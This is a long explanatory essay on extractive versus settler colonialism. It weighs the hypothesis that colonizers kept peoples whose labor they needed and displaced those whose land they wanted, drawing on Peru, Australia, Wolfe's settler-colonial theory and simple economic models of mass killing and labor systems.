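# Exploitation versus displacement in settler and extractive colonialism

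## What is the difference between an extractive colony and a settler colony?

In an extractive colony, a small number of Europeans ruled a large native population and lived off its work and taxes. In a settler colony, European migrants took the land for themselves and forced out the people who lived on it. Colonies ranged between these two types, with Spanish Peru near the extractive end and British Australia near the settler end.

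Spain began its conquest of Peru in 1532. In 1569 the viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, ordered more than a million Andean people to move into newly founded Spanish-style towns (Mumford, *Vertical Empire*, 2012). The towns helped officials collect tribute and priests spread Christianity, according to *Gobernando los Andes*. Toledo's census of 1572 recorded 1,077,697 Indigenous people. A year later he set up the mita, a rotating labor draft that required more than 200 communities to send a seventh of their adult men to the mines every year. Most went to the silver mine at Potosí, and the draft lasted until 1812 (Carpio and Guerrero, *Did the Colonial mita Cause a Population Collapse?*, 2021). When an epidemic struck Peru in the early eighteenth century, the government responded with another general census of Indigenous people, which soon affected both tribute and the mita (*Peruvian Population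 Census of 1725–1740*).

Britain founded its first Australian colony at Sydney in 1788. That August, Governor Arthur Phillip sent boats to count the Gadigal people around the harbor. Peru's rulers counted people in order to tax and draft them, but no tribute or labor draft followed the count at Sydney. Britain treated the continent as terra nullius, land that legally belonged to no one and that it could claim without treaty or purchase. Over the next century and a half, settlers pushed most Aboriginal people off the land they wanted. Australia's 1901 constitution said that "aboriginal natives shall not be counted" in reckoning the country's population. According to the National Museum of Australia, census takers still recorded many Aboriginal people in order to subtract them from the national total.

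A simple hypothesis would explain the contrast: rulers keep people whose labor they need and remove people whose land they need. The historian Christoph Marx, in *Settler Colonies*, comes close to stating it outright. Settlers in Africa depended on African workers, he argues, and so exploited them harshly but did not try to exterminate them, whereas elsewhere the quarrel was over land and settlers drove the inhabitants out. (The claim about Africa is too strong. German troops in South West Africa, now Namibia, killed most of the Herero people after 1904.)

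The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2024* summarizes a related account by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who shared that year's prize. In their account, colonizers who conquered densely populated places had plenty of cheap labor to exploit, and few Europeans moved there. More Europeans moved to sparsely populated places, where there was little labor to exploit.

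That pattern fits the hypothesis, but it also fits other explanations. The same summary notes that a dense population could put up more resistance, so colonizers may have left some peoples in place because they could not remove them. It also emphasizes the diseases that killed European settlers in the tropics, which would have limited settlement whether or not colonizers wanted native labor. Peru and Australia differed on all of these counts, so comparing them cannot show which one mattered. Cases where the explanations predict different outcomes are more useful, such as a colony whose settlers needed native workers and destroyed them anyway, or one where native labor lost its value but the people were not displaced.

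### Extractive colonies, settler colonies and the terms around them

In an extractive colony, a small ruling group lives off the labor, taxes or resources of a native majority that stays in place. In a settler colony, the newcomers intend to stay, take the land and build their own society on it. Displacement means forcing people off land that others want by expelling, confining or killing them. The metropole is the home country that claims authority over a colony, as Spain did over Peru.

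Scholars distinguish extractive colonies from settler colonies in different ways. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson's *Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001) places "extractive states" such as the Belgian Congo at one extreme and "Neo-Europes", where many Europeans settled and copied European institutions, at the other. Marx calls a place a settler colony if enough Europeans settled there voluntarily to secure political control, even as a minority. Kenya and Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) meet this definition, though Africans far outnumbered Europeans in both. The historian Nancy Shoemaker (Perspectives on History, 2015) reserves the term for places where settlers become the majority.

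Requiring a settler colony to have a settler majority makes "settler colonies displace people" true more or less by definition, because a colony whose settlers kept the native population as workers will usually fail to qualify. Under Marx's wider usage, the claim could be false, and we can ask why settlers who all wanted land displaced people in one place and put them to work in another.

### The forms in between

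In her article, Shoemaker reacts against dividing colonialism into just two kinds. She lists twelve, which she distinguishes mainly by what the colonizers wanted, with examples from United States and Pacific history. Several fall between extractive colonialism, as in Peru, and settler colonialism, as in Australia, and it helps to arrange these by how much use the colonizers had for the people already there.

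Missionaries are at one end, since they "need native people to justify their existence," as Shoemaker puts it. What she calls extractive colonialism is close to that end. It is narrower than an extractive colony as defined above, because the colonizers want a single raw material, such as beaver fur, sandalwood or gold. They may destroy or push aside the inhabitants to reach it, but more typically they rely on them as workers and diplomatic go-betweens and for their knowledge of the country, and they often marry into their communities. In trade colonialism, a metropole draws raw materials from a colony and sells it manufactured goods. In transport colonialism, the colonizers want harbors, coaling stations, forts and canals, and they can leave the inhabitants where they are while changing their economy a great deal.

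Planters fit the hypothesis less well. They grew a single crop, such as sugar or cotton, in huge quantities and needed more workers than the native population could supply, so they imported enslaved Africans or indentured laborers. A colony can therefore need labor without needing native labor, and if its rulers can buy or transport substitutes, native workers lose whatever protection their usefulness gave them.

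Settler colonialism itself is at the far end, where the newcomers try to make the original inhabitants disappear. But people could also lose their homes when no settlers were waiting to move in. Shoemaker's "not-in-my-backyard" colonialism covers distant places that a government wants as a dumping ground. Her examples include the British prison colony at Botany Bay and the Marshall Islands, where the United States moved islanders away to test atomic bombs.

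The other five forms are defined less by labor. Imperial power colonialism is the pursuit of territory for its own sake, and Shoemaker includes Tonga's expansion into eastern Fiji in the nineteenth century to show that Europeans were not the only ones to practice it. In legal colonialism, one country imposes its courts inside another. Rogue colonialism is the work of private adventurers and companies, whom the home government may later support or disown. Romantic colonizers want to escape their own society, and usually expect local people to play a part in the fantasy. Postcolonial colonialism is economic dependence that continues after independence.

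These forms could overlap in one place, and one could turn into another. In Hawai'i in the 1820s, sandalwood traders, sailors and missionaries quarreled because each group wanted something different from Native Hawaiians. Within a generation or two, descendants of the missionaries were leading the change to plantations. Shoemaker concludes from this that extractive and missionary colonizers had a use for native people but prepared the way for planters and settlers who did not.

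### Where and when

Europeans settled first around the Atlantic. Spain colonized the Caribbean from the 1490s and conquered Mexico and Peru in the first half of the sixteenth century. On the mainland it combined settlement with rule over a large native population, partly through the encomienda, which granted a colonist the tribute and labor of a named native community. In the Caribbean and Brazil, planters turned to enslaved Africans for labor.

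Farther north, the French in Quebec and the Dutch in New York came mainly for furs and kept to limited areas. Marx describes relations there as less hostile than in the British colonies, whose much larger populations wanted farmland. The United States spread across the continent during the nineteenth century. California's gold rush began in 1848, and the Homestead Act of 1862 offered each new settler 65 hectares.

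British settlement in the Pacific began with Australia in 1788. New Zealand followed, and in 1840 Britain signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs.

Except for the Cape Colony, which the Dutch founded at the southern tip of the continent in 1652, Europe's settler colonies in Africa came late. France invaded Algeria in 1830, and most of the others, including Kenya, Southern Rhodesia and German South West Africa, date from after the European powers divided up the continent in the 1880s. Settlers remained a minority in these colonies. When Southern Rhodesia got its own settler parliament in 1923, it had roughly 34,000 white settlers and 900,000 Africans. Marx gives several reasons for such ratios: malaria confined Europeans to the uplands, most African peoples did not die in large numbers from European diseases, and their political systems were stable. In much of Asia, Europeans traded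 and governed without settling at all.

### Genocide

Historians have called some of these colonies genocidal, and the word has a legal definition. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) lists five acts:

- killing members of a group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- deliberately imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically
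- imposing measures to prevent births within it
- forcibly moving its children to another group

Any one of these is genocide if the perpetrator intends to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such", meaning as a group. Genocide can therefore happen without anyone being killed. Most of the argument over colonial cases is about intent.

A person can intend to destroy a group in order to take its land. A settler who shot people to clear a sheep run might therefore have had that intent even if his motive was only to get the grass, though some would say that this motive rules it out. The lack of a government order does not rule out genocide either, because the Genocide Convention covers private individuals as well as officials.

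Killings can also be hard to prove. In 1838 an Australian court convicted some of the men who had massacred Aboriginal people at Myall Creek. Williams, Tobler and colleagues (2024) report in *Large size of the Australian Indigenous population prior to its massive decline* that after those convictions, written accounts increasingly left out the number of people killed. Sparse records may mean that killers had learned to keep quiet.

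Scholars also disagree about how much the word "genocide" should cover. Seizing land and banning a language can end a society, but neither is itself on the Convention's list of genocidal acts. Roxanne Dunbar-Ortiz considers settler colonialism inherently genocidal under the Convention's terms, whereas Lorenzo Veracini holds that only some settler colonialism is. Patrick Wolfe, who theorized that settler colonies are built to remove native societies, preferred the broader word "elimination", which covers absorption as well as killing. The Convention did not come into force until 1951, so anyone who applies it to the nineteenth century is using it only as a standard for judging history.

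### Disease

Introduced disease killed on an enormous scale in both kinds of colony, and for a long time it was the main explanation for the collapse of native populations. According to the "virgin soil" theory, people who had never been exposed to smallpox or measles had no immunity and died in huge numbers whatever the colonizers did. An essay on the history site Bunk traces the phrase "doomed to die", used to describe Indigenous Americans, through several well-known histories of the 1990s. The essay says Indigenous scholars had been disputing the idea for years, but few people listened.

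The objection is that the number of people a disease kills also depends on the conditions they live in. *Beyond germs* (Cameron, Kelton and Swedlund, 2015) collects arguments against disease as the primary cause of depopulation in North America, and *Disease Has Never Been Just Disease for Native Americans* (Ostler, 2020) blames oppressive policies for Native communities' vulnerability to epidemics. War and hunger made infections deadlier even among people with long exposure to them. Origins' *Early American Contagions* puts smallpox mortality among Union soldiers in the American Civil War at 40 percent, and says that a fifth of those who caught measles died. Social collapse also added to the deaths. The Plymouth colonist William Bradford estimated that one outbreak killed 950 of every 1,000 people in a Native community, and American Indian magazine's *The Plague Apocalypse Is Us* argues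 that so many died largely because almost no one was well enough to bring food and water to the sick.

Forced work also made things worse, and the evidence from Peru is unusually good. Carpio and Guerrero compared districts just inside the boundary of the mita with similar districts just outside it. Both groups had lived through the conquest and its epidemics, but only those inside had to send men to the mines. Surnames vanish from a district when whole families die out or leave, so Carpio and Guerrero used the 2011 voter roll to look for losses centuries earlier. Districts inside the boundary have about 37 percent fewer surnames today. Some of that gap exists because men moved away to escape the draft, but the draft clearly shrank communities beyond what disease had already done.

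Immunity still mattered, as Australia shows. Smallpox broke out around Sydney within 15 months of the first British ships, when the settlers had taken very little land. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that it may have killed half the population. They estimate that about 2.5 million people lived on the whole continent before 1788, with a range of 1.1 to 4.4 million, though older estimates are far lower. By 1930 only about 80,000 remained. The Australian Bureau of Statistics attributes the decline to new diseases, brutal treatment and dispossession.

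Population loss alone is therefore weak evidence of what the rulers wanted. Peru's viceroys worried about the shrinking number of Andean villagers because the mines depended on them, but the villages kept losing people.

People who study AI ask about this history because AI might one day run an economy, and maintain and expand its own machines, without human work. Humans would then lose whatever protection they now get from being useful as workers. The colonial record is one source of evidence about how much being useful as workers protected colonized people.

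## Is removing native people built into settler colonialism?

The historian Patrick Wolfe thought that removing native people was built into settler colonialism. His account, best known from *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), is the main rival to the idea that a people's fate depended on how useful they were as workers.

In Wolfe's account, settlers come to stay, so they need land where other people already live. As long as those people survive as a society with an older claim, the settlers' own claim is open to dispute. Settlers therefore build a society whose laws and institutions work toward ending the native presence, a drive Wolfe called the "logic of elimination". Native labor has little part in it. Cyrus Schayegh's *Settler colonial studies* (2024), a history of the field, quotes Wolfe's view that settler colonies "were not primarily established to extract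 surplus value from Indigenous labour." If he was right, a need for native workers might delay removal, but the colony would still move toward it.

Wolfe's most quoted line is that "invasion is a structure not an event." A landing or a massacre ends, but the settlers' hold on the land continues, along with the laws that protect it. Wolfe was writing in the 1990s, when many scholars called countries such as Australia "postcolonial". The Aboriginal poet Bobbi Sykes answered them with "What? Postcolonialism? Have they left?", which Lorenzo Veracini quotes in *Decolonizing Settler Colonialism* (2017).

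Wolfe distinguished elimination from genocide. He called settler colonialism "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal," a phrase that J. Kēhaulani Kauanui discusses in *A Structure, Not an Event* (2016). Some genocides did not involve settlers, and settlers have ended native societies without killing everyone in them. Kauanui explains that settlers want to eliminate "the native as native," which is why Wolfe counted assimilation as a form of elimination. When a government absorbs native people into settler society, they are still alive but no longer form a separate people with a prior claim to the country. In an interview, The Pinky Show's *What is settler colonialism*, Wolfe described assimilation as getting rid of native people "by converting them into settlers."

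In *The Settler Complex* (2013), Wolfe wrote that new colonists generally try to get native people to work for them and usually give up before long. Native workers could escape into country they knew, where others would help them, and many died of imported diseases. He also thought it bad policy for settlers to rely on people they were trying to get rid of. The founder of New Orleans, Jean-Baptiste Le Moyne de Bienville, advised the French crown to exchange local Indigenous people for Africans enslaved in the Caribbean, because both groups would find it harder to run away in a strange place. Wolfe allowed for exceptions, including Andean mining and the Australian cattle industry. But escapes and disease would also have discouraged a planter who had no wish to eliminate anyone, so the usual switch to imported workers is weak evidence for his theory.

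### Who counted as Black, and who counted as Indigenous

Wolfe had better evidence in the racial rules of the United States, which he compared with those of Australia and Brazil in *Land, Labor, and Difference* (2001) and *Traces of History* (2016). Under the American "one-drop rule", any African ancestry made a person Black. Wolfe thought the rule was obviously meant to maximize the number of slaves. The enslaved population did keep growing after imports stopped in 1808.

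The opposite rule applied to Indigenous people. Non-Indigenous ancestry made a person less Indigenous, and "blood quantum" rules excluded many people of mixed descent from the count of tribal members, which reduced the number of people with a claim to land.

In 1924 Congress extended citizenship to all Indigenous people in the United States, which Wolfe saw as the culmination of a campaign to absorb them. That same year, Virginia barred white people from marrying anyone who was not white, but the so-called Pocahontas exception allowed some marriages between white and Indigenous people. In an essay for teachers, the College Board's *Race and Citizenship*, Wolfe argued that Black people were treated differently because including them as equals "would not add millions of acres to the national estate."

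Australia strengthens the case. White Australians called Aboriginal people Black, yet officials treated them much as American officials treated Indigenous people, including by taking light-skinned children away to raise them in white society. The rules for each group seem to have depended more on what colonizers wanted from it than on skin color.

The timing of the one-drop rule fits less well with the aim of maximizing the number of slaves. Scholars date the rule anywhere from the 1660s to the 1920s, according to Daniel Sharfstein's *Crossing the Color Line*, and people of African descent kept moving into white communities throughout the era of slavery. A different rule, that a child took its mother's status, kept most children of mixed descent enslaved. Wolfe thought the racial line hardened after emancipation, when it could no longer add anyone to the enslaved workforce. It could still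 keep free Black workers subordinate, so a labor motive remains possible, but it is a vaguer one.

Brazil is harder to fit into this account. Colonizers had brought Africans there for their labor too, but after abolition in 1888 the government tried to absorb their descendants through white immigration and intermarriage, which resembles American policy toward Indigenous people. Wolfe's explanation was that descendants of slaves were a majority in Brazil, so a rule that united them would have threatened white power. This is plausible, but if it is right, a policy of absorption is not by itself evidence that colonizers wanted land.

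### Settlers who wanted land and workers

Veracini, who co-founded the journal *Settler Colonial Studies*, drew the line between the two kinds of colonialism more sharply than Wolfe did. He called them "in some ways antithetical formations". Colonial rulers depend on an unequal relationship with the people they rule, so they need those people to remain present and distinct. Settlers want to reproduce their own community in a new place, and they have no lasting need for anyone else in it. They also want their colony to become an independent country, whereas colonial rulers keep theirs subordinate to the metropole.

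In 2017 the historian Robin D. G. Kelley objected that Wolfe had left Africa out. According to Verso Books' *Forum on Patrick Wolfe* (2017), a summary of the debate, Wolfe had treated the colonization of Africa as mainly a matter of labor, whereas Kelley pointed out that colonizers also wanted African land. In South Africa, for example, settlers took most of the land, and white farmers and mine owners depended on African workers.

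Schayegh notes that Wolfe classed South Africa as a colony with settlers, not as a settler colony. But white South Africans, like white Australians, came to stay and wanted land, so excluding South Africa protects the theory by circular reasoning, as requiring a settler majority does. A better defense starts from Wolfe's own premise that elimination means ending societies, since a government can destroy African farmers' independence while keeping the farmers as laborers. But on that reading elimination and exploitation go together, and we lose the contrast between land and labor that made the American evidence striking.

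Sai Englert, a lecturer at Leiden University, argues in *Settlers, workers, and the logic of accumulation by dispossession* (2020) that settler colonies have used both elimination and exploitation, and have even moved from one to the other. In Englert's view, settlers across these colonies jointly take native people's wealth and then fight among themselves over the shares. In a shorter essay for Developing Economics, *What is at Stake in the Study of Settler Colonialism?* (2020), Englert adds that settler workers usually used their unions and parties to demand more exclusion of native people.

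Settlers could have conflicting interests in native labor. An employer may want cheap native workers, while a settler who competes with them for jobs may want them gone. In Palestine under Ottoman and then British rule, as Schayegh recounts, large Jewish growers employed tens of thousands of Palestinians because they cost less than Jewish workers, and labor Zionists attacked the growers for it. Whether native workers kept their jobs could depend on which settlers had more political power.

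Veracini had moved toward this view before Englert's article. Replying to earlier critics in 2017, he wrote that exploitation and elimination "codefine each other" and that neither exists without the other. This fits Africa better than his earlier position did, but it doesn't explain why exploitation prevailed in Natal and elimination in New South Wales.

The choice of cases may have hidden this problem. Schayegh found that about 84 percent of the 243 articles *Settler Colonial Studies* published from 2011 to 2021 dealt with Israel and Palestine, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. Nine were about Algeria, five about South Africa and one about Mexico. Mahmood Mamdani, in *Settler Colonialism*, describes Africa as the continent where settler colonialism lost and America as the place where it won. Scholars who look mostly at places where it won will find that settlers replace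 native people, even if settlers elsewhere did not.

*Settler colonialism, in the traces*, a blog post by the University of Edinburgh research project Whites Writing Whiteness, makes a similar criticism based on southern African history. Colonizers there committed genocide against San and Herero people, but in many other parts of the region, relations between settlers and Africans became routine and outwardly orderly. These relations also varied greatly between districts.

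Extractive rule could be as deadly as settlement. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium owned from 1885 to 1908, company managers used extreme violence to force people to work, and Schayegh cites estimates of several hundred thousand to millions of deaths. He concludes that colonizers who use up workers' bodies also treat those workers as disposable. The Congo is evidence against assuming that colonizers who want people's labor will want them alive, but it does not support Wolfe's theory, since no large settler population replaced the dead.

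### Peoples who did not disappear

Kauanui, who helped found the Native American and Indigenous Studies Association, admired Wolfe's work but objects when scholars cite it and go no further. She argues that writing only about what settlers do to native people can erase native people a second time. Her phrase "enduring indigeneity" means both that Indigenous peoples endure and that settler colonialism has to hold out against them because they are still there.

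One of her examples is Jean O'Brien's study of more than six hundred local histories from Massachusetts, Connecticut and Rhode Island. The local historians wrote that the region's original peoples had died out, though many Indigenous people were living in the same towns. They considered anyone of mixed ancestry no longer truly "Indian". This was the rule of diminishing ancestry that Wolfe described, and here it removed people only from the written record.

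Veracini answers that a logic of elimination differs from accomplished elimination. Wolfe never claimed that settlers had succeeded in eliminating native peoples. The distinction is fair, so the survival of native peoples alone does not refute him.

O'Brien raises a harder objection to his argument in the same 2017 forum as Kelley's. She argues that equating assimilation with elimination hides how Native people used settler institutions to survive. Many Choctaw people accepted individual plots when the government divided up tribal land, and they remained Choctaw. Other communities used a federal law on tribal government to press for recognition as tribes. Officials may have intended such policies to absorb Native people, but Native people sometimes used them to remain distinct.

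Early America raises a related problem, because for long periods settlers there were too weak to eliminate anyone. Jeffrey Ostler and Nancy Shoemaker think that Wolfe's "structure" makes the history too static, and they would rather call settler colonialism "a process, not a structure or an event," as Schayegh reports. Veracini replies that historians of the American borderlands study places where no one had firm control, while he and his colleagues study what followed once settlers had won. This division of work is sensible, but it implies that settlers' power matters as well as their aims, and that power also needs explaining.

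Wolfe made a bigger concession in *Traces of History*. He accepted that the fur trade around the Great Lakes had been fairly unintrusive, with mixed marriages and native middlemen, and that it had made native people dependent but generally had not exploited them directly. In his account, industrialization removed both the need for middlemen and much of the native population. This is close to the labor hypothesis, because native people lost their security when the colonial economy no longer needed their work, although that work was trade rather than wage labor.

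### Can the theory be shown wrong?

The New Zealand historian Tony Ballantyne called the field's definition of elimination "so capacious as to be analytically unhelpful." Veracini, for example, uses the word "transfer" for all the ways settlers make native people disappear and distinguishes 26 kinds, including killing, expulsion, confinement and assimilation.

Veracini replied to Ballantyne that elimination has a clear opposite in the colonial ruler's effort to keep the ruled population distinct. We could therefore test any policy by asking whether it preserved or dissolved the line between native people and settlers. But a reservation keeps native people distinct, and Veracini also lists confinement as a form of elimination.

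Wolfe's response to changes in Australian law shows how hard it is to test his theory. In 1992 the High Court ruled in *Mabo v Queensland* that native title to land could still exist, and a 1993 law set out how Aboriginal people could claim it if they proved a continuous connection. Most observers saw this as a settler state giving something back, but Wolfe, who developed his theory partly in response, argued that it tied Aboriginal people more tightly into a settler system. He had a point, since communities that settlers had driven off their land would struggle to prove a continuous connection to it. Still, if both refusing and granting land rights count as elimination, as do both withholding and extending citizenship, it is hard to think of a policy that would count against the theory.

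The claims of Wolfe's worth keeping are the narrower ones that evidence could disprove. He expected governments to count more people as members of a group when they wanted its labor and fewer when they wanted its land. The United States and Australia mostly fit this prediction, but Brazil does not without further explanation. He also expected settlers to keep pressing for native land whether or not they could use native labor. A colony would be evidence against him if its settlers wanted native people's land and had the power to remove them, but kept them for generations because they needed workers, provided that nobody then reclassified it as something other than a settler colony.

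That is another reason to prefer a wide definition of a settler colony, such as Christoph Marx's. The Middle East Research and Information Project (MERIP) describes a similar usage, in which dispossession, forced labor, expulsion and genocide are all possible results of settlers' permanent claims to land. This usage distinguishes outcomes that Wolfe groups under a single word. People whom settlers put to work, confined to reservations or shot may all have lost the same land, but anyone asking whether labor protected people needs to know which of these happened.

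## When does a conqueror gain more by keeping a population than by removing it?

The labor hypothesis concerns whether a people's work or their land is worth more to their rulers. Some simple arithmetic illustrates what the answer depends on, using invented numbers and assuming a conqueror who cares only about income.

Suppose the conqueror takes a territory with N households and L acres of usable land. Each household produces y a year and needs s to live on. Controlling it costs the conqueror c, which pays for soldiers, overseers and tax collectors. What remains, y − s − c, is the labor surplus. The conqueror has three options:

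- Keeping the households as workers or taxpayers yields N(y − s − c) a year.
- Removing them and renting the land to newcomers yields Lv − K, where v is the yearly rent of an acre and K is the yearly cost of removal.
- Leaving them alone yields zero.

Two hypothetical territories each have 1,000 households, and land in both rents for 0.10 an acre. Hunters in one range over a hundred times as much land as the farmers in the other, who live close together.

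| | Farmers | Hunters |
|---|---|---|
| Acres | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Surplus per household | 4 | 1 |
| Yearly cost of removal | 500 | 5,000 |
| Yearly income from keeping them | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Yearly income from removing them | 500 | 95,000 |

The conqueror would keep the farmers and remove the hunters, mainly because of the land-labor ratio, the amount of usable land per available worker. Each household of hunters occupies 1,000 acres, which newcomers would rent for 100 a year. Allowing for the cost of removal, the conqueror would prefer to keep a household of hunters only if it yielded a surplus of more than 95. For a household of farmers, the threshold is 0.5. The hunters' smaller surplus matters less, since keeping them would bring in only 4,000 even if each household yielded 4, as the farmers' do.

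Suppose next that the farmers' surplus falls to zero, perhaps because a mine closes or imported workers become cheaper. Keeping them now yields nothing and removing them still yields 500, so the conqueror removes them, even though they have done nothing to provoke it and their land is worth no more than before. But if removing them cost more than the 1,000 a year their land would bring in, the conqueror would do best to leave them alone, despite gaining nothing from them.

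The value of the land can change too. Land earns rent only if someone is ready to use it, so land worth nothing to a conqueror may become valuable a decade later, once settlers have brought livestock and found a market for wool. The conqueror would then have a reason to remove people it had previously ignored.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example leaves out trade. People left alone might sell furs or food to the newcomers, so leaving them alone can be worth more than zero, and removing them would end that trade.

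It also treats the costs of control and removal as fixed, when both depend on whether native people run away, fight or ally with a rival empire. If fighting is expensive enough, settlers may prefer to buy land, a choice economists have modeled as raiding versus trading. The home government may also forbid removal or forced labor, and some colonists will refuse to kill for profit, while others will kill out of hatred even if they lose money by it.

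Usually no single conqueror weighs all the gains and losses. A rancher may get the land while the government pays the soldiers who clear it. Removal can therefore go ahead even when it costs the colony as a whole more than it brings in.

The largest simplification is to treat keeping people and removing them as separate choices. If the conqueror could take the hunters' land and then employ them as ranch hands, at a surplus of 1 per household, the land and labor together would yield 96,000. The need for labor would then keep people alive and nearby, but they would still lose their land.

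### A model of mass killing

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) analyzes a similar choice in a country with two groups, one of which holds power. The groups can accept a division of the country's income or fight over it, and the group in power decides whether to kill members of the other. Killing them leaves fewer people to share resource rents (income from land or minerals beyond the cost of working them), but it also eliminates what they would have produced.

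A simple example, again with invented numbers, shows how the two effects work against each other. A country has a ruling group of 600 people, a second group of 400, and oil rents of 10,000 a year. The law divides the rents equally, so each person receives 10 and the second group receives 4,000 in total. If the rulers collect 4 in taxes from each member of the second group, they recover 1,600. They would be 2,400 a year better off if they killed or drove out the whole group.

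If the group's 400 members were more productive and the rulers could collect 12 from each of them, the taxes would come to 4,800. The rulers would lose 800 by removing the group, so they would do better to keep exploiting it. If the oil rents doubled, the group's share would rise to 8,000 and the rulers would again gain by removing it. This is why Esteban and colleagues expect more mass killing where resource rents are large and less where labor is productive.

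They also expect more of it where institutions limit how unequally rulers can share the rents, which is surprising, because such limits look like protection. In the example, though, rulers who could keep all the oil money would have no financial reason to kill anyone. The second group would cost them nothing, and any tax at all would make it worth keeping. Once the law entitles each person to 10, each person becomes an expense. A duty to share therefore protects the weaker group only if something also stops the rulers from killing its members. (Leaving a group with nothing has its own dangers, since it may rebel, and rulers may kill to prevent that.)

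The last condition listed is polarization, which is highest when a society is divided into two large, opposed blocs. Rulers would gain little by removing a tiny minority, because it has little claim on the rents.

Colonial land fits this reasoning fairly well. Native people who stay on their land get to use it, much as the second group gets its share of the oil money. If a distant government recognizes their title but cannot control its settlers, the settlers have to pay for land they could otherwise take, so they gain by getting rid of the owners.

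Esteban and colleagues tested their predictions on data from after 1945. Comparisons of countries and of ethnic groups both supported the prediction that resources such as oil, gas and diamonds make mass killing more likely. This finding applies only indirectly to colonies. Oil and gas bring in a great deal of money with few workers, whereas most colonial farms and plantations needed many. Most of the governments in the data also ran independent states and were dealing with their own citizens. And colonizers who wanted land could often get it by expelling or confining people, which a theory of when rulers kill does not cover.

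### Taking over an existing system of labor

The cost of controlling a household, taken as given in the arithmetic, varied a great deal in practice, partly because some native governments already had ways of making people work, and a colonizer could take these over.

In *Indigenous Origins of Colonial Institutions*, Arias and Girod (2011) studied this question in 454 territories covering the Americas, most of them modern states, provinces or departments. For each territory, they recorded how people had organized labor and tribute fifty years before the first European expedition arrived, so that Europeans could not have influenced these practices.

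Arias and Girod scored each territory from 0 to 2 on labor and on tribute. The labor score was 0 if no political or religious authority could mobilize workers, 1 if leaders could call on communal labor, and 2 if authorities regularly drafted people for public works or to cultivate fields. The tribute score was 0 if nobody collected tribute regularly, 1 if local leaders did, and 2 if some of it went to an outside ruler, as in the Aztec and Inca empires. A territory counted as having low hierarchy if both scores were 0, high hierarchy if both were 2, and medium hierarchy otherwise. About 12 percent of territories were low, 60 percent medium and 28 percent high.

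They then looked at how long colonists took to settle each place, counting it as settled when a governor or mayor arrived, and at which labor systems existed there fifty years later. They classified labor as "free" if workers made their own agreements with employers, without coercion or quotas.

| Native hierarchy | Average years from first expedition to settlement | Estimated probability of free labor |
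|---|---|---|
| High | 22 | 38% |
| Medium | 89 | 60% |
| Low | 167 | 78% |

Cusco, the Inca capital, had a colonial government within a year of the first expedition, while Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of the continent, did not have one for 360 years. Minerals also attracted colonists, and territories that had them came under colonial government after 51 years on average, compared with 111 for those without. But even after Arias and Girod controlled for resources, elevation, latitude, distance from Europe and whether the first expedition was Spanish or British, each step up the hierarchy scale more than doubled the rate of settlement.

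As hierarchy rose, free labor became less likely and three kinds of forced labor became more likely: the encomienda, rotating labor drafts like the mita, and the enslavement of Indigenous people.

Why would colonists find it easier to exploit people who already had powerful rulers? Arias and Girod (2012) answer with a bargaining model, in a later version of the paper. A colonist can leave the native leader in place and split the output with him, or get rid of him and deal with the workers directly. Output is f₁ with the leader's help and f₀ without it, and the leader could get u elsewhere. If the two bargain as equals, the colonist ends up with

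½(f₁ + f₀ − u).

Suppose that f₁ is 100 and u is zero. In a hierarchical society, most of the work would continue under a new master, so f₀ might be 80 and the colonist would get 90. In a society where people work together because of kinship or a leader's personal standing, much less would continue. If f₀ were 20, the colonist would get only 60. The leader's bargaining power depends on how much work would stop without him, and an empire with offices and tax rolls could replace him more easily.

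Conquerors also gained less from keeping people who could easily escape. Hunters and gatherers could leave more easily than people who lived by intensive farming or a specialized craft, because they already knew how to live on the move. The Spanish conquered central Mexico in two years, but many of the mobile peoples to the north remained a threat for more than a generation. In some places the Spanish made peace only by promising Chichimec leaders food, clothing, land and farm tools. Controlling these people would have cost more than their labor was worth.

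Colonists could build a new labor system in places that had valuable resources but little native hierarchy. Arias and Girod argue that they did so when the resource was profitable enough to cover the cost. They estimated in 2011 that the probability of African slavery was 60 percent in territories suited to sugar and 32 percent in those suited to cotton. Native hierarchy had no clear effect on this probability.

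The published article, Arias and Girod (2014), covers 439 territories and draws the contrast more sharply. Colonists forced local people to work where a native administration was already doing so. They brought in forced workers from elsewhere where no native administration was doing this and there were natural resources to exploit. This agrees with the economist Evsey Domar's theory that scarce labor leads to serfdom or slavery only if someone has the political power to stop workers from leaving.

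Consistent with the labor hypothesis, colonists arrived soonest where they could most easily live off native labor. But the hypothesis is incomplete, because whether they used native or imported workers also depended on which were easier to control.

Arias and Girod recorded labor systems but not what happened to native people, which is an important limit of their study. Free labor in a territory could mean that colonists paid Indigenous workers, or that European settlers worked for one another on land from which they had driven the Indigenous population. Territories with little hierarchy had a high rate of free labor, as we would expect if settlers displaced people there, but this does not show that they did.

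In territories with low hierarchy, more than 150 years passed, on average, between the first expedition and the first colonial governor. For much of that time, colonial governments in effect left people alone, though this did not keep out disease, traders or slave raiders. The delay suggests that conquerors who had no use for people's labor often had no immediate use for their land either. Once they wanted the land, the people living there had little to offer in exchange for being allowed to stay.

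### Population density and disease

Hierarchical societies also tended to have large populations, and the 2011 analysis did not separate the two. Perhaps the number of people mattered more than how they governed themselves.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2002), in *Reversal of Fortune*, found that population density in 1500 predicted where Europeans later lived. They split 91 former colonies at the median density. The sparser colonies averaged 0.8 people per square kilometer in 1500, and by 1900 Europeans made up an average of 18.7 percent of their population. The denser colonies averaged 9.1 people per square kilometer, and their European share in 1900 averaged 4.7 percent.

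Acemoglu and colleagues write that sparse population "enabled or induced" Europeans to settle in large numbers. This wording leaves open whether Europeans settled because there was too little labor to exploit or because there was too little resistance to keep them out.

The arithmetic has the same ambiguity, since more households would raise both the income from keeping people and the cost of removing them.

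The European share of the population is also an awkward measure, because displacement raises it. If 100 settlers live among 900 native people, they are 10 percent of the population, but if 800 of the native people then die or flee, the same settlers are half of it. Acemoglu and colleagues note that much of the native population of New Zealand and North America did not survive colonialism, so some of the gap in European share between sparsely and densely populated colonies may reflect deaths rather than migration.

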